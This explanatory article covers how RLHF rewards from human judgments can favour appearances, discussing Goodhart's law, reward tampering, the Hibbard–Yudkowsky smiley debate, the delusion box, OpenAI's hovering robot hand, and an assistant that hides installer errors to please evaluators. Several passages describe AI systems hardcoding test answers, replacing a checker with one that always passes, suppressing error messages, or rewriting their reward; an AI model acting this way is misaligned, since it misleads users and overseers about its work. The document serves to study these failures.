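# Reward from human judgment, video and written feedback, and how appearances can satisfy it

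## How judgments and recordings become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system attempts a task many times and receives a number, called the reward signal, after each attempt. A training program adjusts the system so that behaviour becomes more frequent when high numbers follow it and rarer when low numbers do. The result is a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually with some randomness. For a robot, the situation may be a camera image and the action a movement of the arm. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy gives every possible response a probability.

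In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to measure how well an egg is scrambled, yet almost anyone can recognise a scrambled egg. The researchers therefore had people judge the behaviour and built the reward from their judgments. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard stage in training chatbots. The reward depends on what the evaluator, the person or model judging the behaviour, could see and understand, so it can be high for behaviour that looks good but isn't.

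### From the event to the trained policy

Suppose a robot tries to open a drawer while a camera records part of what happens. A person watches the recording and either rates it or chooses between it and another recording. The reward model, a network separate from the robot's policy, learns to predict these judgments and then scores attempts that no person watches. Training adjusts the policy until its attempts score well with the reward model.

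The reward model is used because human time is limited. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They typically spent three to five seconds on a pair and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

Information about what actually happened can be lost at any step between the event and the reward, starting with the recording. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people cannot give informative feedback on what the recording leaves out. In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the raters' viewpoint and an object, so that it appeared to grasp the object without doing so. Automatic evaluators have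 the same limitation. One robot reward model studied by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, receives eight frames of each attempt, so an event that leaves no trace in those frames cannot affect the score. An evaluator with a partial view also has to fill in the rest using assumptions about what probably happened.

Raters can make mistakes even when they see everything relevant. They have limited time, their attention lapses, and pay per item encourages haste. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that people overlook security holes in code written with an AI assistant, and that a confident tone can raise the score of a wrong answer. Raters also often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives figures from three RLHF projects, in which raters agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons, and with the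 researchers on 77% and 63%.

The reward model learns from only a sample of these judgments, and it picks up whatever features went along with approval. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, name length, formatting and an authoritative tone among the usual candidates. The last gap opens during training, when the changing policy produces outputs unlike those the raters saw and the reward model has to extrapolate. According to Wang and colleagues, replacing people with an AI judge or a test program does not close these gaps, because the judge has its own blind spots and a test that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

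### From comparisons to numbers

Developers usually ask for comparisons, which some tasks make easier to give than absolute marks. To turn comparisons into a reward they assume that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring output a to output b depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

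Equal scores give each output a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% probability, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each recorded pair, the network scores both outputs, the formula converts the difference into a probability, and the training program adjusts the network to raise the probability of the recorded choice. The adjustment is largest when the network gave the recorded choice a low probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every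 score would change no prediction.

The scores are fitted to the raters' choices, and the formula has no term for whether the drawer was open. If raters regularly mistake a shut drawer for an open one, the scores that fit best will share the mistake, and more data of the same kind will only estimate those mistaken scores more precisely. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This accounts for accidental wrong answers, but not for a camera angle that misleads every rater in the same direction.

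### What training does with the reward

A policy trained on reward alone would end up producing only its highest-scoring output, over and over. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting policy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.) The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times this divergence. As Korbak and colleagues show, the best possible policy under that objective has a simple form:

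new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to where it started and the less the reward influences it. Training runs only approximate this optimum, but it is a good guide to the direction in which they change the policy.

Take a robot whose attempts end in one of three ways, and set β to 0.4.

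| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(reward / 0.4) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 20% | 0.9 | 9.49 | 1.90 | 54% |
| Failure that looks like success | 10% | 0.8 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 21% |
| Visible failure | 70% | 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 25% |

Real successes have more than doubled, and so have false positives, the failures that the evaluator scores as successes. Both grew at the expense of visible failures. This happened even though the reward model scores real success highest and its scores correlate with the truth at about 0.8 over the starting attempts. False positives multiply because they score 0.8 in a population where most attempts score 0.1, so the policy doesn't have to represent the evaluator or intend to mislead it. If the reward model had scored false positives at 0.1 as well, their share would have fallen to about 4%, and real success would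 have reached 65%.

When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more frequent if and only if its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it competes with. The starting average here is 0.33, well below the look-alike's 0.8. Under stronger optimisation, the result depends on which outcome scores highest. With β at 0.1, the same rewards give 84% real success and 16% false positives, because real success scores slightly higher and stronger optimisation amplifies the difference. If the look-alike scored 0.95 instead, real success would rise to about 55% at a β of 0.1 but fall to 42% at 0.05, and the share of false positives would approach 100% as β shrank further.

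In the example, the evaluator mistakes a shut drawer for an open one on one attempt in ten before training and one in five afterwards, despite being no worse at judging. The mistake is an honest one, but the additional cases occur because training selected behaviour that triggers it. Purely random errors do not have this effect, since they don't favour any particular kind of failure. An accuracy figure measured on the starting policy's attempts can therefore be correct and still be of little use for predicting accuracy on the trained policy's attempts.

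Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, followed an error of this kind through both stages in language models. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. They proved that, if the preference formula holds, the learned reward favours agreement with a user's false belief exactly when raters' average preference, measured in log-odds, leans towards agreement. With this measure, a few emphatic rejections of agreeing answers can outweigh many mild preferences for them. They then took factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the best-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts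 and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment begins with finished reward models, so it supports the step from reward to behaviour more directly than the step from raters to reward.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it was meant to track once people or machines start optimising it. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from 1975, was about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind the law. One is imperfect correlation, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Another is extreme optimisation, which pushes a system out of the range where the correlation held.

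Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Random error explains part of this. If the measured reward is the true reward plus random error, optimisation partly selects outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, so the true reward falls short of the measured one. But if the errors were well-behaved, the true reward would still keep rising, so the observed decline needs a further cause. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that over-optimising the measure can be either useless for the true goal or harmful to it, depending on the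 tail of the error distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur.

The KL penalty gives limited protection. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping training early, with the policy moving less far along the same curve. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, got better results with a different penalty, which discourages the policy from reaching unusual situations as well as from choosing unusual actions.

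### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking means gaining high reward without doing what the designers intended, but the term is hard to define exactly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. They found that almost no useful substitute qualifies when all policies are considered, including those that act at random. Laidlaw and colleagues use the word hacking only when optimising a reasonable substitute leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. The robot in the table would not count, since its real success rose from 20% to 54%. This stricter definition avoids calling every mediocre result a hack, but the wider one is more helpful for rewards based on appearances, because the strict one leaves out cases where false positives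 double while true success still rises.

Reward tampering is a narrower term for interfering with the sensor, record or program that produces the reward. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of test cases for detecting reward hacking, contains clear examples of tampering and of gaming without tampering. In one, a model that has to write a program for sorting documents into groups writes the expected answers for the known test documents into the program. The model has gamed the test, but the test still runs exactly as its designers wrote it. In another, a model working on a number puzzle tampers with the test by replacing the function that checks solutions with one that always reports a pass.

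Cameras make it harder to decide what counts as tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) includes interference with the information that reaches the reward program. It gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. Under the paper's definition, a system tampers with its observations if it changes how they relate to the world beyond the range its designers intended. Turning a camera to look around is within that range, while taping a picture over the lens is not. A robot arm that comes to rest in front of the lens could be classified either way. Wang and colleagues put camera-angle tricks in the same class as rewriting tests.

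Whether a problem is classified as gaming or tampering affects how developers address it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends a more accurate reward model against gaming. Greater accuracy may not help against tampering, and developers may instead have to secure the reward model's training feedback and the software and hardware that compute the reward.

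## A proposal to reward machines for human happiness seen on camera

In his 2001 column *Super-intelligent Machines*, published in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a learned reward for machines far more intelligent than people, sixteen years before Christiano and colleagues built rewards from human comparisons. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics forbid robots to harm people, but laws are ambiguous, and Hibbard worried that a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes. He preferred to shape what the machine learns by giving it values that amount to love for all humans.

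In this design, relatively simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers then build the recogniser into a more complex machine as its innate values, so that human happiness reinforces the machine's behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions would serve as further values, along with measures such as health and wealth. The recogniser acts as a reward model, except that it stays fixed once it is built in.

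Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he recommended modelling machines on a mother who values each child and attends to the one in need. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interests.

### The smiling-faces objection

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes the passage, in which Yudkowsky asks whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley in the same class, and whether a superintelligence with that network as its values would fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this on public mailing lists that June.

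Yudkowsky's *Re: Two draft papers*, a message of 12 June 2006, contains the fullest version of the objection. Suppose the training set contains three human smiles labelled positive and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled negative. Later the recogniser is shown two new human smiles and three smileys, among other things. One rule accepts only the human smiles, and another accepts the smileys as well. Both rules fit every training example, so the training set does not show which one the recogniser has learned.

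Any capable system can tell a smiley from a human face, because the images differ. Deciding whether the smiley should count as happiness takes information that neither image contains. The system can't simply reject images unlike its training examples, because a smile on a badly burned face is also unlike them, and the designers would want it to count. Yudkowsky used an often-told story about a US Army neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect cloudy days. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same pictures. The story may be apocryphal, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

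In a message of 6 June, Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI cannot manufacture molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for making them. By the time it is powerful enough to do so, the smileys may far outweigh people's frowns. Suppose the reward adds up the scores of all faces, and the recogniser gives a human smile 0.95 and a molecular smiley only 0.6. Eight billion smiling people would then produce 7.6 billion points, and thirteen billion smileys would produce 7.8 billion. If each smiley were a tenth of a micrometre across, all of them would fit inside a grain of sand. Averaging the scores would remove the reward for making more faces, but any artificial face that scored above the human average would still raise the reward.

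Past accuracy cannot rule this out. Even a recogniser that scores 99.9% on photographs has been tested only on faces that already exist, not on objects that nobody has made yet. An error too rare to appear in the test is enough to cause the failure if the system can find and mass-produce objects that trigger it. Designers could add smileys, dolls and masks to the negative examples, but each addition excludes one kind of substitute without showing that none remain. The objection does not show that a particular recogniser would favour smileys, and the tiled galaxy is speculation about a machine that nobody has built.

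### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face. In his first message in the exchange (5 June 2006), he also wrote that he had never proposed a network like the army's. He argued that recognisers would be more accurate than people by the time anyone could build a superintelligence.

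Yudkowsky answered that a system may know what its designers meant without that knowledge affecting its reward. This answer is strongest against the 2001 design, which takes its recogniser from "relatively simple machines" and then keeps it unchanged. The planning part of such a machine could become far more intelligent while the part that computes the reward stayed the same, so the scenario contains no contradiction.

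By then Hibbard had changed the design in a 2004 paper. One set of learning processes would keep relearning who is human and who is happy, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another set would learn behaviour from the happiness that the first set detects. On 7 June Hibbard repudiated fixed recognition and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version. In that version the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any person, treats death as maximum unhappiness, averages over people and gives unhappiness extra weight. It also models what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another.

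Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He imagined tiny molecular speakers, instead of smileys, playing messages of approval for the machine's definition of happiness. Hibbard replied on 15 June that people broadly agree on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with them will learn this consensus.

Unlike the 2001 design, the revised system is continually corrected, so people can reject a smiley the first time one appears. This works only while the corrections come from real people. The system takes agreement from whatever it currently recognises as human, so if it ever accepts an artificial figure as human, that figure's "agreement" counts too. Hibbard explains how the system could learn the right classification from consensus, but not why it would pursue honest agreement over manufactured agreement when both bring the same reward.

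Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different error, which was that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He called the smiley argument moot. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the error with a machine that performs brain surgery on a person, who then rewards it whether or not it helps them. This failure can occur even if the recogniser makes no mistakes, so improving the recogniser would not help. The faces are human and the smiles are real, but a smile no longer indicates that the person's life is going well.

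### The delusion box

A machine could also leave people as they are and change the signal from its camera. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with a hypothetical device, the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent supplies a program d along with its ordinary action, and the box applies the program to the incoming observation:

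observation received = d(original observation).

At first, d passes everything through unchanged. The paper compares four idealized agents with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in what gives them utility. Each agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
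|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

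Let p be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects without the box. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box has an expected reward of at least p, because a working box always gives a reward of 1. Not using it has an expected reward of at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore certain to have the higher expected reward when p > 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and possibly sooner.

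The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if the box can display success in three steps and real success takes ten, a probability above 1/128 is enough. The prediction-seeking agent makes errors when it predicts the outside world, and it can remove them by generating a monotonous signal for itself.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It can learn nothing about the world behind the box from a signal it programmed itself, so using the box constantly would cut off its supply of information. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows its true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as full theorems. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general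 intelligence. Such an agent would not fix Hibbard's proposal, however, because its utility contains no term for human happiness.

The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and let all other information through, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace what they see. Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's program. Under simplified conditions, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because its reward is always 1 while the box is running and only a change to its program can reduce it. A reward based only on human happiness could thus produce the self-interest that Hibbard warned against in 2001.

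### Utility defined over a model of the world

Hibbard's answer was to stop computing utility directly from observations. In the design of Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. The utility function then assigns values to states of the world inside that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

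Here h is the history, q is the learned model and z is a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The agent works out how probable each z is, given everything it has done and observed, and averages their values, weighted by probability. If the agent has switched on a delusion box, its history includes that action, so a picture of a happy person that it inserted itself is no evidence that anyone is happy.

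One of the paper's examples amounts to a switch that is either on or off and is reset at random every fourth step. The agent can observe the switch directly, or it can use a delusion box to display any position it chooses. It scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch's position. If utility depended on the display, the agent could make the display match its action and score 1 every time. When utility is defined over the modelled switch, the box only hides information the agent needs. By watching the real switch, the agent predicts three steps out of four correctly and guesses the other, for an average of 0.875. If it used the box, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

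Happiness is a harder case than the switch because nobody can observe it directly. In Hibbard's other example, the agent must infer a variable from related signals, and he proved that this agent will not use the box either. He also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not rewrite its own utility function. One assumption is that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, which rules out the situation that made Ring and Orseau's agents concerned with survival.

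The two examples are not a general proof. In both, random changes in the world make continued observation valuable. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further reason to observe. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the model must also be accurate, but points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters first. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

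Connecting the utility function to the right part of the model is harder. Designers have to describe a person or that person's health in words, images or other data before the agent has learned its model, and an algorithm must then find the matching structure. The 2011 paper assumes that such algorithms exist. In its toy examples the match is unambiguous, but "happy human" could match several structures in a rich model, and one of them might include the smileys. Yudkowsky's question about classification therefore applies here too. Extracting what a trained network represents about hidden facts is itself a research problem.

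Even a correct match would not stop the agent from changing people, because a surgically contented person really would be content in the model. Hibbard's 2014 book addresses this by rating each person's future life as that person would rate it today. Suppose a plan would alter someone to enjoy lifelong confinement. The altered person might rate that life at 1, while the same person today would rate it at 0.1. Hibbard's utility function uses 0.1. To obtain this rating, the agent shows a simulation of the present person an interactive view of the future and records the simulated person's rating between 0 and 1. It then averages the ratings over the people alive now, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

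This removes the direct reward for altering people's values, but it requires a faithful simulation of every living person. Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe for machines to serve humanity's old values after people had changed, so he had the agent relearn people's values periodically. But each update would also include any change in those values that the machine itself had caused.

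## A simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about hypothetical machines. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from a system that researchers actually trained. The post announced the method of Christiano and colleagues, which OpenAI and DeepMind developed together and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In one task, a simulated robot had to grasp items, and people judged its progress by comparing short video clips. The robot learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video but wasn't one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reprints the post's animation, which shows the hand hovering near a yellow ball on a platform.

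### The training loop

The method runs three processes at once. The policy acts in the simulator while a training program adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. The system sends a person pairs of clips from these attempts to choose between. It also keeps refitting the reward model to the person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The clips change as the policy does, so the person keeps judging recent behaviour.

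For each pair, the rater can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues instructed their contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in the clip.

Because a person can judge only a small share of the footage, the system tries to pick useful pairs of clips. It trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the judgments, and uses their average as the reward. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the three models disagree most. Disagreement is a rough sign that another judgment would be informative, but on some tasks this selection did worse than picking pairs at random.

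Collecting judgments throughout training mattered more. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the policy for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. In DeepMind's companion post, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) attributed this to the reward model extrapolating too generously once feedback stopped. They considered continued feedback a crucial safety feature because a person can spot and correct unwanted behaviour.

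### The backflip

The method's most famous success was a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It took about 900 judgments and less than an hour of a person's time, or under four seconds per judgment. The policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, of which the person saw roughly 45 minutes, or about 1%, in 1.5-second clips. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, mainly for backward rotation, with smaller bonuses for height and other movement. The robot trained on that formula also flipped, but OpenAI judged the result much less elegant.

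Christiano later recalled, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI. But in the Atari experiments, 5,000 judgments cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. On eight standard robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human judgments did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

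The standard tasks came with a ground-truth reward, so the researchers could check the trained policies against it. The backflip had none, so they judged the result by watching videos, as they had during training. This was reasonable for the Hopper because it can move only within a vertical plane, and a camera facing that plane records all of its movement. A clip of a full backward turn with an upright landing is therefore good evidence of a backflip. Checking a grasp from the same camera used in training would repeat the raters' mistake.

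When Christiano and colleagues set up the standard tasks, they removed the penalty for large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, from the usual reward formulas because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. In the grasping task, the camera view did not show whether the hand held the object, but the researchers could not remove that requirement because it was the goal of the task.

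### What one camera loses

A camera turns a scene with three dimensions into a picture with two. In the simplest model of a camera, a point in the scene appears in the picture at

x = f · X / Z and y = f · Y / Z,

where X and Y are its sideways and vertical positions, Z is its distance from the camera and f is a constant of the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves x and y unchanged. Every point along a straight line from the camera therefore lands on the same spot in the picture, and the picture alone cannot show how far along the line the point is.

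Suppose the ball is 100 centimetres from the camera. A hand 10 centimetres wide could close around it, or hover 5 centimetres nearer the camera, directly between it and the ball. The hovering hand would look about 5% wider, but a rater who spends a few seconds on an unfamiliar simulated hand is unlikely to notice. Having two eyes doesn't help, because a flat screen shows both eyes the same picture. The rater also can't tell from the hidden part of the ball, since a real grasp would cover part of it too.

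A lift could have shown whether the hand was gripping the ball or hovering in front of it, because only a gripped ball rises with the hand. But clips of one or two seconds often end before a lift, and early in training the policy may not attempt one.

The judgments that led to hovering may all have been sensible. A rater who sees one clip of a hand waving far from the ball and another of a hand apparently on it should choose the second. Training then brings the hand into line with the ball more often. Once real grasps and hovering look alike, raters choose each about half the time or mark a tie. The reward model then gives them similar scores, so the result depends on which behaviour the policy finds first and repeats more easily.

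Hovering is easier than grasping because the hand only has to reach a position, while a grasp also requires the fingers to close correctly around the ball. If 2% of early attempts end in hovering and 0.01% in a grasp, hovering is 200 times as common. If training raises both in the same proportion, that ratio stays the same, and once all other outcomes are gone, more than 99% of attempts end in hovering.

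Better inputs to the reward model would not have solved this. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, the reward model receives numerical readings from the simulator, while the person sees only video. If the grasping task worked the same way, the reward model may have had enough information to distinguish a hovering hand from a gripping one. It would still have learned to score them alike, because it was fitted to the judgments of a person who treated them alike.

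The training loop's usual safeguards are weak against this kind of error. More judgments fixed the Pong policy because anyone can see when a rally is producing no points, but more judgments from a rater who sees a grasp only reinforce the mistake. The three reward models learn from the same misled judgments, so they will tend to give hovering similarly high scores, and the system will be unlikely to request more judgments about it. The "can't tell" button helps only if the rater realises that the picture is ambiguous. Krakovna and colleagues recommend additional feedback to keep a policy from exploiting an inaccurate reward model. That advice suits the Pong failure better than the hand failure, which they attribute to the human feedback itself.

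### Thick white lines

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to estimate depth. For example, a hand can cover a line only if it is closer to the camera than the line is. Once evaluators can see that the hand is too close to the camera, they prefer clips of real grasps, and the reward model learns to score those grasps higher than fake ones. Training can then move the hand's behavior toward real grasping without any change to the learning algorithm.

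The reward would not have revealed the fault. Raters approved of the hovering and the reward model predicted their approval, so the training curves would have looked successful. Someone had to find the error by other means, such as looking more closely at the video, viewing the scene from another angle or checking the simulator's record of where the hand was.

The cue also had to provide the depth information missing from the camera's view. More clips or a sharper picture from the same angle would have left the depth ambiguous. A second camera or a contact reading from the simulator could also have worked. But if a program can check for contact reliably, developers can base the reward on that check directly instead of using human feedback, whose main attraction is that it works for tasks no program can check.

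The lines solve only the problem of depth. A hand at the right distance might rest against the ball without gripping it, and a rater would need another cue to see that. Casper and colleagues class an evaluator's limited view as a tractable problem that developers can address within RLHF, for example by showing the evaluator more, but they class people's inability to judge difficult work as fundamental. As evidence, they cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. A better view is enough for the robot hand because almost anyone can recognise a grasp once they can see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) later developed a general theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened, and tried building that limited view into the training method.

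### How much the example can support

The only evidence for this case is two sentences and an animation in OpenAI's blog post. OpenAI did not report how many training runs produced hovering, how often raters mistook it for a grasp, or how well the robot grasped after the lines were added. Later works often cite the research paper for the example, but neither the paper nor its appendices mention a grasping task. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) correctly cite the blog post in *AI Finds A Way*, their collection of surprising AI behaviour. They obtained new first-hand accounts for many of their other cases, but not for this one.

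Retellings have also added details. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of systems that mislead people, adds that the robot had never touched the ball. That may be true, but OpenAI wrote only that the robot appeared to be grasping. The example is good evidence that training on human judgments can produce this failure, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. Since it is nearly a decade old and comes from a simulator, it also can't show how often robots trained on video scores in 2026 do anything similar.

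Whether the hand "deceived" anyone depends on the definition. OpenAI wrote that some policies "trick the evaluators", which in everyday speech suggests intention. *AI Deception* defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth, and does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. It therefore counts the hand's behaviour as deception, while noting that the behaviour arose without the AI being explicitly aware of the evaluator. This wide definition is useful for recording harm, since the raters were wrong whether or not the robot intended to mislead them.

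It is less useful for choosing a remedy. The survey also discusses "AI lie detectors", which would compare a system's output with its internal representation of the truth. A policy that has only learned to move a hand to a certain place might not represent what the rater believes, or perhaps even whether the ball is in its grip. Such a detector could find nothing wrong, but the white lines would still work.

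Moving the camera to one side, without further training, could have tested whether the policy had learned anything about the camera. If the policy had only learned where to put the hand, it would leave the hand there, and the gap between hand and ball would become visible. A policy that tracked the rater's line of sight would instead move the hand to block the new view, provided its inputs included the camera's position. OpenAI reported no such test, and a learned hand position is enough to explain what it described.

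In an interview that July, 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei, who co-wrote the post, called the method "one little bit of progress" on a single safety problem. He mentioned AI systems tricking people as one of the problems that remained.

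## An assistant that hides its error messages

An AI assistant working on a computer reads web pages, runs commands and changes files, but the user rates the result after seeing only a short reply or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a mathematical theory of what RLHF teaches a policy under partial observability, meaning that the evaluator sees only part of what happened. The robot hand that hovered in front of the ball is a simple case of partial observability. The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software.

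The user wants CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips, which needs Nvidia's drivers. The assistant types commands into a terminal, and the evaluator later reads a log of the output. Once the drivers are installed, the assistant can stop, or it can run the CUDA installer normally, which logs either a success or an error. It can also add "2>/dev/null" to the command to discard any error messages. A successful installation then still appears in the log, but a failed one doesn't, so the log looks as if the assistant had never tried.

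### True return and apparent return

The theory describes an attempt as a sequence of states, s, which includes everything relevant about the computer at each step. The true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards for those states, as the evaluator would value them with full knowledge. The evaluator sees only the observations O(s), which here are the log. Since several sequences can produce the same log, the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that sequence s′ took place given the observations o. The apparent return is the true return that the evaluator expects under this belief:

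G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all sequences s′.

The evaluator therefore has the right values and is unsure only about the facts. The belief can be any set of probabilities that add up to 1, whether or not it is reasonable. Two errors measure how far appearance departs from fact:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

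If every attempt is worth either 1 or 0 and the evaluator always reaches a definite verdict, the average overestimation error equals the share of attempts that are false positives.

This simplified example does not use the paper's numbers. The installation succeeds half the time. An evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA in the log assigns a 90% probability to nothing having been attempted (worth 0) and 10% to a hidden failure (worth −6), and so values the log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

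| Outcome | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | A success message | 6 | 6 |
| Installation fails, error shown | An error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |
| Nothing attempted | Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

A hidden failure is slightly worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Averaging over successes and failures gives the value of each policy:

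| Policy | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors is no better than doing nothing, but it looks far better than installing honestly, even to an evaluator who isn't gullible. If the evaluator assigns probability b to "nothing was attempted", an empty log looks worth −6 × (1 − b). This is better than the −5 for an honest error message whenever b exceeds one sixth. An evaluator who is 80% sure that an empty log conceals a failure will still rate it at −4.8.

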